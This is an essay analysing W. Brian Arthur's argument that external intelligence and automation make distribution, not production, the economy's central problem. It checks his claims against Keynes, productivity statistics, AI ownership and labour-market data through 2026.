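# W. Brian Arthur's "Where is technology taking the economy?" and the problem of distribution

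## What did Arthur argue, and what is "external intelligence"?

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the essay *Where is technology taking the economy?* in McKinsey Quarterly, the consulting firm McKinsey's business magazine, in October 2017. Arthur argues that the economy has entered a new period, which he calls the distributive era. The economy already produces enough for everyone in principle, he writes, but the jobs through which people get a share are becoming harder to find, so who gets what now matters more than how much the economy produces. He attributes this to a change in where businesses get intelligence, which used to come from their workers and now increasingly comes from algorithms and machines.

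Arthur earned degrees in electrical engineering, mathematics, operations research and economics, and held a chair at Stanford from 1983 to 1996. In the late 1980s he led a group at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, that developed complexity economics. It studies how people explore, guess and react to the results they jointly create, instead of making the standard assumption of perfectly rational actors in equilibrium.

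Economists know Arthur best for his earlier work on increasing returns, the tendency of a product or firm that gets ahead to get further ahead. The textbook view was that a growing firm eventually runs into diminishing returns, so several firms end up sharing the market. In a 2018 podcast with the investor Marc Andreessen and the host Sonal Chokshi, *Network Effects, Origin Stories, and the Evolution of Tech*, Arthur recalled wondering why the VHS video recorder had beaten Betamax, which he thought was the better machine. Small early events gave VHS a slight lead. Rental shops then stocked more VHS films, so more people bought VHS recorders, and shops stocked still more VHS films, until the market was locked in to VHS. Arthur wrote up the theory in 1983 and sent it to four leading journals in turn, but it was not published until 1989.

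The 2017 argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is moving out of human workers and into a digital economy that largely runs itself, which Arthur calls the autonomous economy.
2. The physical and digital economies together now produce enough in principle for everyone. Arthur names this stage the "Keynes point", after John Maynard Keynes, who foresaw it in 1930.
3. Jobs, the main means of access to what the economy produces, are getting scarcer.
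4. Distribution therefore replaces production as the central problem, and distribution is a matter for politics.

Arthur's claim that the economy produces enough is about present output, so it doesn't depend on what algorithms can do. His claim about jobs depends heavily on external intelligence, because if machines took over only routine work, displaced workers could move into work that needs judgement, as many did before. His conclusion about distribution requires both plentiful goods and a shortage of jobs. If jobs were plentiful too, the only disputes would be the ordinary ones over pay.

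Arthur had set out much of this six years earlier in *The second economy* (McKinsey Quarterly, 2011). His first example was airport check-in. After a passenger puts a card into a machine, computers take three or four seconds to check the flight, the passenger's travel history, the seat, the security records and perhaps the aircraft's weight balance before the boarding pass comes out. Freight passing through Rotterdam sets off a similar chain of automated processes, which replaced the work of people with clipboards. Arthur called the sum of all such processes, which people design but do not run, the "second economy". He compared it to the roots that connect aspen trees underground, and estimated that it would be as large as the physical economy in about two decades.

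Arthur was already worried about distribution in 2011, when he wrote that the second economy would create wealth whatever anyone did and that "distributing that wealth has become the main problem". At that time he still counted police, teachers and doctors as safe, because their work needs human judgement and human contact, and he allowed that some new part of the economy might generate new jobs. By 2017 he expected machines to take over more kinds of work. He wrote of the externalisation of "human thinking and judgment", and he replied "I am not convinced" to economists who expect replacement jobs. He also declared that the Keynes point had arrived, and he extended his discussion of the consequences to party politics and a basic income. In the 2018 conversation he said that "autonomous economy" would have been a better term than "second economy", and his page *The Autonomous Economy* now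 presents the two essays together.

### Three morphings

Arthur divides the digital revolution into what he calls morphings, which arrive roughly every 20 years, each brought on by its own set of technologies. In the 1970s and 1980s, integrated circuits made calculation cheap. Engineers could design on a computer, managers could track stock in real time, and geologists could estimate the chance of oil. In the 1990s and 2000s, networks joined computers together, and distance mattered much less. An architecture firm in Seattle could design a tower and leave the detailed drawings to lower-paid workers in Budapest. Arthur credits this phase with offshoring and modern globalisation.

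The phase that began around 2010 grew out of cheap sensors for light, position, pressure, temperature, blood chemistry and much else. They produced enormous amounts of data, and engineers built algorithms to interpret it. These algorithms learned associations from examples instead of following rules that someone had written out, so they could link a pattern of pixels to "cat" or a customer profile to an offer of a $1.2 million mortgage. In the 2018 conversation, Arthur recalled that Intel's chief technology officer had told him around 2010 when the average sensor would fall below about ten cents. He knew this would matter, he admitted, but did not foresee that the data would bring in learning algorithms.

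Arthur's emphasis on sensors explains some of the results better than others. Driverless cars depend on cameras and lidar, but language models learn mostly from text that people wrote and put online, so the networks of the 1990s contributed more to them than any sensor did. This is a flaw in his history, but his argument about jobs and distribution doesn't depend on that part of it.

### Intelligence outside the worker

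Arthur defines intelligence as the ability to make appropriate associations or, where action is called for, to sense a situation and act appropriately. It does not require conscious thought, deduction or understanding. His example is the jellyfish, which has no brain. Its chemical sensors detect food drifting nearby and trigger a network of motor neurons, and the animal closes around the food. An algorithm that helps a fighter jet avoid a collision works similarly. It senses the situation, computes possible responses, picks one and acts. Intelligence in this sense does not need a single controller, because an appropriate response can come from many simple parts interacting.

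This definition is so broad that even a thermostat meets it. It still fits Arthur's purpose, because an employer who pays a clerk to approve loans is paying for appropriate responses and has no stake in whether understanding produces them. But by this definition, "intelligence has become external" was already true, in a small way, of the first thermostat, so Arthur's argument has to depend on the range of situations in which machines respond well.

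Arthur's best example is a phone app for borrowing money while shopping, which he saw at a financial technology company in China. When the customer speaks, one algorithm identifies the voice, others look up the customer's bank accounts, credit history and social-media profile, and others weigh the results. A credit offer appears on the phone within seconds. A loan officer used to do all of this. Arthur's point is that the company assembled the officer's job from separate programs, like Lego pieces, instead of using a single program. He expects whole industries to rebuild themselves this way instead of automating their old procedures one at a time.

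Arthur compares the scale of the change to that brought by printing. Before the 15th century, he writes, information was kept in manuscripts in monasteries. Printing made it external, so lay readers could read it, argue over it and build on it, which sped up the Renaissance, the Reformation and the rise of science. He argues that intelligence is now becoming external too, and since intelligence is the *use* of information, he sees no reason to expect a smaller effect.

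The comparison with printing conflates two meanings of "external": outside anyone's head, and available to the public. A manuscript was already outside anyone's head, and printing changed who could get hold of its contents. Arthur's intelligence is external because it is outside the worker, but that doesn't make it public. A model that a company keeps on its own servers and rents out by the query is outside every worker's head but inside one firm. In that respect it resembles the big vellum books that Arthur described in the 2018 conversation as chained to desks.

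### From pattern recognition to general models

Arthur acknowledged that the algorithms of 2017 were specific to their domain, so one that could read lips could not recognise faces. He wrote that they relied on statistical associations, "not genius deductions".

Neither limit describes the systems of late 2026. One model can draft a contract, write a program and translate a letter. Companies also run such models as agents, which receive a goal, plan the steps, use other software, check the results and carry on. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models can now do deductive work too. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three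 because of a sign error.

This mostly supports Arthur's thesis. His claim that judgement was moving outside the worker went well beyond the evidence in 2017, when each algorithm recognised one kind of thing, but it is far easier to defend now. His picture of the Lego box needs changing, though. People chose and joined the pieces in the lending app, whereas an agent can do a good part of the joining, so some of the work he left to engineers is becoming external too. One general model can also replace many of the narrow components that a company once took from dozens of sources, which puts its supplier in a much stronger position than the maker of a voice-recognition routine ever had.

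Arthur gave his own view of the newer systems in March 2025, in a dialogue with Long Chen, president of the research institute Luohan Academy, published as *What Makes Us Human* (2025). He dated generative AI to 2022 and described it as able to construct things such as real-estate contracts, mechanical tools and computer programs. He thought someone looking back from 2100 would pick AI as the obvious economic event of the 2020s. He compared it with the printing press, but he had made the same comparison in 2017 for much weaker algorithms, so it is little guide to how far he thinks the newer ones go beyond them. More informatively, he expected AI to automate part of the jobs of lawyers, architects, engineers and machine designers, and he even mentioned a four-hour working week.

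Arthur doubted that AI thinks. He said that a washing machine washes clothes as a person would, but nobody takes it for a person. This is consistent with his jellyfish example, since on his definition a machine can replace a worker's judgement without thinking. He also expected change to come more slowly than many technologists did, and thought it might take 10 to 15 years to work through, or 25 to 40.

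### A drive in Los Angeles

In October 2011, Arthur predicted that if he were driving in Los Angeles in 15 years' time, he would likely be in a driverless car, in traffic where the cars communicated with one another. Those 15 years ended in October 2026.

Driverless taxis do carry paying passengers in Los Angeles, operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The trade newsletter Road to Autonomy, in *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026), put Waymo's paid trips in California at 315,000 a week in June 2026, up from roughly 122,000 at the end of 2024, with an average length of 3.9 miles. That is about 64 million passenger miles a year, or one mile for every 5,000 or so that drivers in California covered in 2024 (326 billion in total, according to the US government's *Highway Statistics Series*). Counting the miles that the cars drive empty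 would raise the share, but even doubling it gives only one mile in 2,500. The share in Los Angeles must be higher, since the service clusters in a few cities, but a given drive there is still far from likely to be driverless. Even among taxi trips in California, only a fraction were driverless in figures up to September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*.

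Waymo suffered a further setback on 11 November 2026, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways, including those around Los Angeles (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it had offered them. These were failures of intelligence by Arthur's definition, because the cars sensed an unusual situation and did not act appropriately.

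Arthur was right that driverless cars would exist but badly wrong about how common they would be. He seems to have moved the date, since in the 2025 dialogue he still looked forward to riding in a car without a steering wheel during his lifetime. The error matters for the rest of his argument because a machine that can do a job displaces nobody until it is widely used, and with driverless cars that delay has already lasted years.

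### Who owns external intelligence?

Arthur discusses ownership in only a few sentences in 2017. He writes that the advantages of being large or early are limited because the components of external intelligence "can't easily be owned" and tend to slide into the public domain. Data are also hard to own, since companies can gather them from non-proprietary sources. He expects large technology companies and free, shared resources to coexist.

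This is an odd claim from the economist who showed how much being early can matter. His example of the lending app does not support it either. The app consults bank records, credit histories and social-media profiles, and it works only as long as the holders of that data give it access. Later in the essay, Arthur warns that unregulated markets often concentrate as "companies that get ahead lock in their advantage".

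In the 2018 conversation he again took both sides. When Andreessen raised the investor Peter Thiel's view that every product ends up as either a monopoly or a commodity, Arthur called it "basically on target". Later Chokshi asked how a company could keep an advantage when everyone has the same building blocks. Arthur replied that a bank could gain one by automating its lending, but that the gain could be "rapidly commoditized". The two answers are compatible if we distinguish the firms that use external intelligence from the firms that supply it. When every bank can buy the same credit-scoring model, no bank keeps the benefit for long, but the seller of the model may still have no competitors.

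Even when a component is free, a company may be gaining a hold on the market. Arthur told a story he had heard about Sun Microsystems, which had spent a fortune developing the programming language Java. In the story, Sun's accountants wanted to charge heavily for Java, but someone slammed a copy of Arthur's article on increasing returns onto the chief executive's desk, and Sun gave the language away. Where increasing returns hold, giving a product away builds the user base that later locks the market in.

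Who gains from automation depends partly on whether firms compete to supply it. Suppose a loan decision costs $100 when a person makes it and $5 when software does, a saving of $95. If many firms can supply the software, competition pushes the price towards $5 and borrowers get nearly the whole saving. If one firm controls it, that firm can charge not far below $100 and keep most of the $95, though it would probably cut the price somewhat to sell more loans. The software is the same in both cases, and just as many loan officers are out of work. But in the second case most of the saving goes to the firm's shareholders instead of to everyone who borrows, and other people get a share only if the government taxes the profit.

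In his most hopeful passage, a sidebar to the 2017 essay, Arthur imagines an economy in which autonomous processes provide everything at no cost. Nobody earns wages and measured output is zero, yet "we would be fully provided for". But Arthur takes the zero price for granted, and if an owner charged for the goods, people without wages could not pay. The economist Tyler Cowen has made the optimistic case independently of Arthur. According to a listener's notes on one of his lectures, Cowen observed that "No one is talking about Gutenberg the billionaire" and expects AI to become a commodity whose gains go to its users.

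The evidence from 2026 differs by component. Models tend to move towards the public domain. Chinese developers release strong open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download for free and run, and the best of these are some months behind the leading American systems. American companies are adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the adopters. This pattern is close to what Arthur predicted. The committee chairs behind the report also warned that removing the models later would take years, which is the kind of lock-in he studied in the 1980s.

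Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. A lead of some months over the free models is worth a lot if customers will pay for the best, and a company can restore that lead by releasing a new model each time the free ones catch up.

Arthur's claim fails most clearly on hardware. His components were algorithms and data, and he left out the machines that run them. A downloaded model still needs chips, and most of the money for chips goes to Nvidia. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that the company's third-quarter net income was $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of about 56 per cent. Arthur's example of a commodity business in 2018 was airlines, whose margins he put at usually under 10 per cent. Unlike Gutenberg's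 rivals, who could build their own presses, Nvidia's have so far not managed to produce equivalent chips at anything like its scale.

Driverless taxis show another way to reach the same result. Waymo carries every paid driverless passenger in California, which Road to Autonomy attributed largely to permits. Several rivals are licensed to test their cars there but may not charge fares. Even if the components of a driverless car were free to all, Waymo would for now collect all the fares there.

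## Is enough already produced for everyone?

Arthur's point about Keynes refers to a prediction in Keynes's lecture *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes first gave it as a talk to several small societies in 1928 and expanded his notes into a lecture in June 1930. By then the world was in a depression, and people commonly said that rapid economic progress was over. Keynes thought the slump was hiding the long-run trend, and he tried to work out how well people would live a hundred years later.

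### What Keynes predicted

Keynes calculated that if capital grew by 2 per cent a year, the world would have seven and a half times as much of it in a century. He also thought technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. From this he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by about 2030, which requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year over the century. He thought the struggle for subsistence would then be over or nearly over, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population.

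Neither condition held, but the growth forecast was still good. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming has grown by 2.1 per cent a year since 1947. That rate would produce Keynes's eightfold rise in a century, although output per hour is not the same as the standard of life.

Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because satisfying those needs puts them above their neighbours. He wrote that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general level. He claimed only that absolute needs might soon be satisfied, so that people would prefer to put their energy into something other than getting richer. Andreessen disputes a broader claim than this when he argues that human wants have no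 limit.

Keynes thought people would still need some work to be content, and that a fifteen-hour week would be enough. This forecast has been much less accurate than the one about growth. A full-time week in the United States is still around 40 hours, and the economist Kaushik Basu's essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* (Project Syndicate) describes the prediction of an age of leisure as "far off the mark". Americans took most of the gain as more goods and services instead of more free time. People who could have afforded to stop at the living standards of 1930 mostly chose not to, which is a reason to be cautious about declaring that an economy produces enough.

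Arthur's summary of the lecture is inaccurate. He says Keynes predicted that there would be plenty for everyone by about 2030, but that machines ("robots, he thought") would make jobs, and therefore the means of getting a share, scarce. Keynes did not mention robots. He did warn of technological unemployment, but he was describing 1930 and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Arthur moves the problem to 2030, which makes it a consequence of abundance rather than a difficulty on the way there.

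The permanent problem Keynes foresaw was leisure, rather than access through jobs to what is produced. He dreaded what ordinary people would do once they no longer had to struggle for a living. He wanted the remaining work "to be as widely shared as possible", but for the sake of contentment, and he never asked how someone without a job would pay the rent. He expected the distribution of wealth to become less of a worry. Society put up with unjust customs because they helped capital accumulate, he wrote, and could drop them once there was enough capital.

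So the problem of access is Arthur's own idea, and he can't cite Keynes to support it. He may still be right, because Keynes supposed that people would be eight times better off "on the average", and an average can rise eightfold while some people gain nothing.

### Arthur's sum

Arthur's evidence that the United States has reached the Keynes point is a single sentence in brackets. He divides total household income of $8.495 trillion among 116 million households and gets $73,000 each, "enough for a decent middle-class life". His figures match a table of Census Bureau estimates in 2013 dollars, copied on the Chinese-language website Wenxuecity. The table lists 115.6 million households with a mean income of $73,487, and multiplying the two gives $8.496 trillion. The prices were therefore about four years out of date when Arthur wrote.

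In the same table, half of all households had less than the median income of $53,046, and nearly two-thirds had less than $75,000. Equal shares would have given the household in the middle an extra $20,000 a year. Arthur's point concerns this gap between the mean and the median.

An equal share of household income would be larger today. The Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* gives a median household income of $83,730 for 2024. If the ratio of mean to median were the same as in Arthur's figures, an equal share would have been about $116,000. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third between 2013 and 2024, so the real gain is perhaps a sixth. The true equal share is probably higher, because incomes at the top have grown faster. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that since 2009, after inflation, income had risen by nearly 30 per cent for the richest tenth of households, 20 per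 cent at the median and nearly 17 per cent for the lowest earners.

Households are an awkward unit for Arthur's calculation, though, because a person living alone gets as much as a family of five. His data work out at $28,155 per person, which would give a family of four a comfortable $112,620. But for a person living alone in an expensive city, $28,155 would not ordinarily buy a middle-class life. It is also less than the $31,864 that the median non-family household, typically one person, already had.

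The Census Bureau measures income before tax, so some of the $73,000 would have to pay for schools, roads and defence. The total also counts some money twice, because it includes both workers' pay before tax and Social Security, the federal pension funded largely by a tax on that pay. In Arthur's data, Social Security came to about $574 billion, or nearly 7 per cent of the total. However, the measure leaves out benefits in kind, such as publicly funded health care, which are worth a lot to poorer households.

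None of these accounting issues overturns the result. A harder question is whether total income would stay at $8.5 trillion if it were shared equally. If every household received $73,000 whatever it earned, an extra hour of work would bring the worker almost nothing, and many people would work less. Rich households also do much of the saving that pays for new investment. No large economy has tried such a scheme, so nobody knows how far output would fall. The typical household would lose by the change if total income fell by 28 per cent, because an equal share would then be below the old median of $53,046. That leaves plenty of room for modest redistribution, but it is much less certain that complete redistribution would leave the typical household better off. Arthur uses the calculation to illustrate how much there is, and does not propose sharing it equally.

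Equal incomes would not produce equal access to everything either. Factories can make more washing machines when more people can afford them, but the number of flats overlooking Central Park can't grow in the same way. If households that used to earn $30,000 had $73,000 to spend, many would look for better housing, and where builders could not add homes quickly, higher rents would absorb much of the gain. Such goods are close to Keynes's relative needs, because equal sharing can't satisfy a wish to live somewhere better than most people do.

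"Everyone" here means everyone in the United States. The world produces over $110 trillion a year for just over eight billion people, or roughly $14,000 each. That is about a sixth of American output per person, and households would not receive all of it, because output also includes investment and government services. Money goes further in poor countries, so an equal share would end extreme poverty, but it would not buy an American middle-class life. Production is therefore still a central problem for the world as a whole, and Arthur's claim is reasonable only for countries that are already rich.

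### If everything were free

Arthur thinks that official statistics understate how much the economy provides. In a sidebar that imagines an economy where everything is free, he first asks why digital technology has not produced high growth in gross domestic product (GDP) or in productivity. GDP is the quantity of goods and services multiplied by their prices. Email costs users almost nothing, so GDP falls when it replaces letters, which people pay to send. He accepts that this may be offset if email helps other businesses produce more or if postal workers move to more productive jobs, but he believes the overall bias is downward. In the extreme case, where everything is free, he puts both GDP and productivity at zero.

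GDP does not have to fall when something becomes free, because people can spend the money on something else. A family that used to spend $100 a year on stamps might now spend it on a restaurant meal. As long as somebody is available to cook the meal, spending is as high as before, and the family has the meal as well as its free messages. GDP falls only if people keep the money, or if they choose to earn less because they need less, as in the shorter working week that Keynes expected.

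Arthur also conflates nominal and real GDP. Nominal GDP uses each year's prices, while real GDP, the version behind the growth figures in the news, removes changes in prices. A collapse in price therefore does not by itself lower real GDP. Suppose people send 100 letters at $1 each in one year and 200 letters at 10 cents each in the next. Nominal output falls from $100 to $20, but real output, measured at the first year's prices, doubles from $100 to $200.

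Arthur's point still holds in a narrower form. The calculation works for letters because statisticians can see that the cheap letter and the expensive one are the same product. But email was a new product with no price, so it gets no weight in the total, however much people value it. GDP figures therefore leave out more as more of an economy's new services resemble email.

Arthur writes that as autonomy increases there is "no reason" to expect productivity to grow as it traditionally has, but this claim does not hold. Productivity is output divided by the number of workers, or by the hours they work. In an economy with no priced output and no workers, it is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. But productivity could rise very fast as an economy approached that point. If automation cut the value of output by half and hours of work by nine-tenths, output per hour would be five times as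 high. Productivity would have grown much faster than it traditionally has, while most workers lost their jobs.

### Did free services hide the growth?

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), published shortly before Arthur's essay, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson tested other economists' version of the idea behind the sidebar. American productivity had grown by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015. These economists suspected that the slowdown was largely an illusion, because smartphones, social networks and downloads give people benefits that the statistics miss.

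Syverson first calculated how large the missing benefits would have to be. In the 2016 working paper, he estimated that GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, if growth had not slowed. The published article gives "$3 trillion or more", and Chicago Booth, the university's business school, gives his figure for 2017 as $9,200 per person. He accepted that people get far more from the internet than they pay for it. But people have always valued many products at more than their price, and GDP has never included the difference, which economists call consumer surplus. To explain the slowdown, new technology would have to have increased this surplus by $8,400 per person since 2004.

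Syverson then looked for signs of so large an addition and did not find them:

- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries. If unmeasured digital benefits were the cause, the slowdown should have been larger where people produced or used more digital technology, but he found no such relationship.
- Most estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet came to less than a tenth of the missing output. The largest came to about a third, and it rested on very generous assumptions about the value of people's time online.
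- For the illusion to account for the whole slowdown, productivity in the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to rise by 363 per cent in 11 years.
- If companies were paying workers to make things and then giving those things away, national income should exceed national output, since the wages would appear in the accounts and the products would not. Income did exceed output, by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP a year. But the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was booming, and the extra income was profit, while labour income fell.

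He did not consider any one of these results decisive, but together they make it hard to believe that free services account for most of the slowdown that Arthur wrote the sidebar to explain.

The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein took a view closer to Arthur's. Official productivity growth had averaged 2.0 per cent over the sixty years to 2017, and he believed this was an underestimate, perhaps a substantial one. The two positions are compatible, because if statisticians missed one percentage point of growth every year, before and after 2004, then growth was always higher than reported but still slowed. Feldstein's view supports Arthur's claim that there is more to go round than the figures suggest, but it does not help explain why growth was slow.

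Syverson's data end in 2015, before free AI chatbots were available, and such services surely add to the benefits that GDP leaves out. By his method, to account for a gap of $8,400 a year per person, free AI services would have to be worth an average of $700 a month to each American, including infants, beyond anything they pay. Some users may well value them that highly, but an average that high is not plausible.

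The puzzle is also smaller now, because productivity growth has recovered. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 2.1 per cent for 2025. Quarterly figures vary too much to be of much use. In January 2026, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked an annualised rate of 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025 to heavy investment in AI. The rate was down to 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4 per cent in the second. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) then reported 3.6 per cent for the third. Over the year to that quarter, growth was again 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

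That is higher than the 1.5 per cent a year of 2007 to 2019 and equal to the average since 1947. Arthur expected the spread of free digital services to pull the official figures down, but so far they are growing at their traditional rate. AI may be adding to growth, but a return to the long-run average is weak evidence of it and no sign that GDP is heading towards zero.

### What is the extra output for?

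Cheap technology can spread everywhere without shrinking the economy, as the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle (2026) explains in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*. She was not writing about Arthur, but her argument applies to his sidebar. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Light became almost free, as email did later. Electricity generation is now only about 2 per cent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 per cent, although the country could not function without either. People spent what they saved on other things, which came to make up most of the economy. Coyle expects AI’s share of GDP to fall in the same way as its output gets cheaper.

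Coyle complains that most research on AI and growth is about how much more AI will let people produce, and hardly any is about what the extra production will be for. She thinks growth comes from meeting human needs, and that "solved problems are not the drivers of growth". The printing press transformed society, but once books were cheap, growth depended on problems that people had not yet solved. A monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might instead have expected printing to drive the economy from then on. Coyle guesses that value will now shift towards human relationships, trust and things made by hand.

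If Coyle is right, Arthur was too quick to treat the problem of production as solved. By "enough" he means enough of what people already know how to make. An economy may make enough food and clothing for everyone and still have far too few carers, or no treatment for a common disease. Arthur partly concedes this in his essay, since he expects a great increase in paid work looking after the elderly.

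But Coyle's argument also has a gap, because a need adds to GDP only when somebody can pay to have it met. Spending moved from candles to other goods because the people who saved money on light still had incomes. A person who loses a job to a machine may have more unmet needs than before and less money to spend on them. Coyle cites growth scenarios from Anthropic in which the economy grows by 15.4 per cent a year while unemployment stands at 12 per cent. The unemployed would have no share in the growing output unless they had another source of income.

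## Are jobs ceasing to give people a share?

Arthur's third step, that jobs are getting scarcer, is the most disputed. He accepts that new jobs have replaced lost ones in the past. The car put blacksmiths out of work but created jobs in car factories and road building. He doubts the same will happen this time.

Jobs can stop giving people a share either by disappearing or by paying workers a smaller part of what businesses earn. Arthur writes mainly about jobs disappearing. American figures since 2017 show little sign of that, but clear signs that workers' share of business earnings is shrinking.

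### Horses and a second offshoring

Arthur borrows his first comparison from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Horses lost their jobs when motor transport arrived and never found others. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early 20th century and about three million by 1960.

The comparison is useful because demand for transport boomed over the same period, but this didn't help horses once engines could do the pulling. A horse could still draw a cart in 1950, though its work was worth less than the hay it ate. In the same way, new wants create jobs only if satisfying them takes people, and a job supports someone only if it pays more than the cost of living.

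Horses could provide only muscle power, but the men who drove them could learn to drive lorries, and their children could become clerks. The comparison with horses would apply to people only if machines could do nearly everything that people are paid for, and do it for less than a person needs to live on. External intelligence brings that closer, though machines are still far from being able to do plumbing or nursing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee noted other differences in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), including that people can own capital and vote.

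In his second comparison, Arthur describes the movement of work into software as offshoring to a virtual country. He says that the jobs lost to real offshoring "were not replaced". This is wrong for the United States as a whole, where payrolls grew by about 15 million jobs between 2000 and 2017, but much closer to the truth for particular towns and workers. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese imports eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011.

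In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used employment records from 2000 to 2019 to trace what happened next. After 2010, the number of jobs in the places most exposed to Chinese imports more than recovered. However, the new jobs were mostly in lower-paid services and went mainly to people who had been too young to work when the factories closed. The share of local people in work stayed low.

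Arthur also writes that technological unemployment "has many forms", because many displaced people end up in low-paid, part-time or gig work instead of on the unemployment register. This is a fair point, so the unemployment rate alone can't show whether jobs are ceasing to give people a share.

### How lost work comes back

The standard reply to Arthur is easiest to follow in the framework of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a list of tasks, each done by workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves a task from workers to machines, which reduces demand for labour. But it also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and this raises demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks that people do better than machines also appear, which raises demand for labour too.

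Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours, and software then does six of those hours' work at almost no cost. The same number of contracts now needs only 40 per cent of the labour. To keep all the lawyers busy, clients would have to order two and a half times as many contracts. If the price also falls by 60 per cent, they would be spending the same total on contracts as before. If they spend less, some lawyers have to find other work, but the clients have money left over that can pay for it.

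In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues measured the supply of new work by comparing the Census Bureau's lists of job titles across decades and looking for additions, such as wind-turbine technician. They found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. This is strong evidence against assuming that today's jobs are all there will be. But before 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, while afterwards it was mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

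*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarises Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how quickly new tasks replaced automated ones. From 1947 to 1987, new tasks appeared roughly as fast as existing ones were automated, but from 1987 to 2017 they appeared at only about half the rate of automation. This gives some support to Arthur, who was writing at the end of the weaker period. AI could make the balance worse, because new tasks used to go to people by default until someone built a machine for them, whereas a general model can attempt a new task as soon as it appears.

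### Andreessen's reply

Andreessen gave a version of this reply in a 2018 podcast with Arthur and Chokshi. Citing the economist Milton Friedman, he said that human wants are infinite and that yesterday's luxuries, such as air conditioning, become today's needs. He suggested that half the population might one day work as psychiatrists to the other half. Rapid productivity growth, he said, would make people richer and produce "a fountain of new jobs". He added that American unemployment had dropped below 4 per cent that day. Productivity growth was also very low, and he argued that it would be high if a wave of machines were replacing workers.

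The example of the horses shows the weakness of the argument from wants. The argument from data is better, but it doesn't quite rule out what Arthur described. If displaced workers move into badly paid, unproductive jobs, unemployment stays low and average productivity grows slowly, both of which Andreessen observed. Some automation also saves very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it "so-so" technology, good enough to replace a worker but not much better than one. Arthur's 2017 essay opens with a possible example at Oslo Airport, where one machine printed his luggage tag and a screen showed him how to attach it himself.

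Arthur made neither of these points. He agreed that there would be "plenty of new jobs" but said the problem was the lag before they came. In Britain in the 1850s, the economy was booming while people were "almost being worked to death", and it took 30 to 60 years for workers to get a decent share of the gains. He was optimistic that "eventually, we'll get on top of this".

This is a considerable retreat from Arthur's position in 2017, when he refused to assume that the lost jobs would be replaced and expected fewer jobs and shorter working weeks. A shortage that ends after some decades is much closer to Keynes's "temporary phase of maladjustment". It would still be serious, since 30 to 60 years is most or all of a working life. But it calls for help during a transition, rather than the permanent substitute for wages that a permanent shortage would require.

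His example also fits a different problem. Victorian Britain did not lack work, and children did 12-hour shifts, but most workers did not get a fair share of the proceeds. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent.

### Jobs and pay since 2017

Unemployment was a little over 4 per cent when Arthur's essay appeared in October 2017. Nine years later it was 4.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and in November 2026 it fell to 4.0 per cent. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so a better test is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. That share was just under 79 per cent in late 2017. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts it at 80.7 per cent, so roughly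 two and a half million more people are in work than would be at the 2017 rate.

Job growth has been slow, however. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, and the average gain over three months was 47,000. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said this pace was enough to keep unemployment from rising because net immigration was near zero. Some reports said the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Berger attributes the reported drop to new population estimates that the Bureau applied from January 2026 without revising earlier months. An experimental series that corrects for the change shows growth of 337,000.

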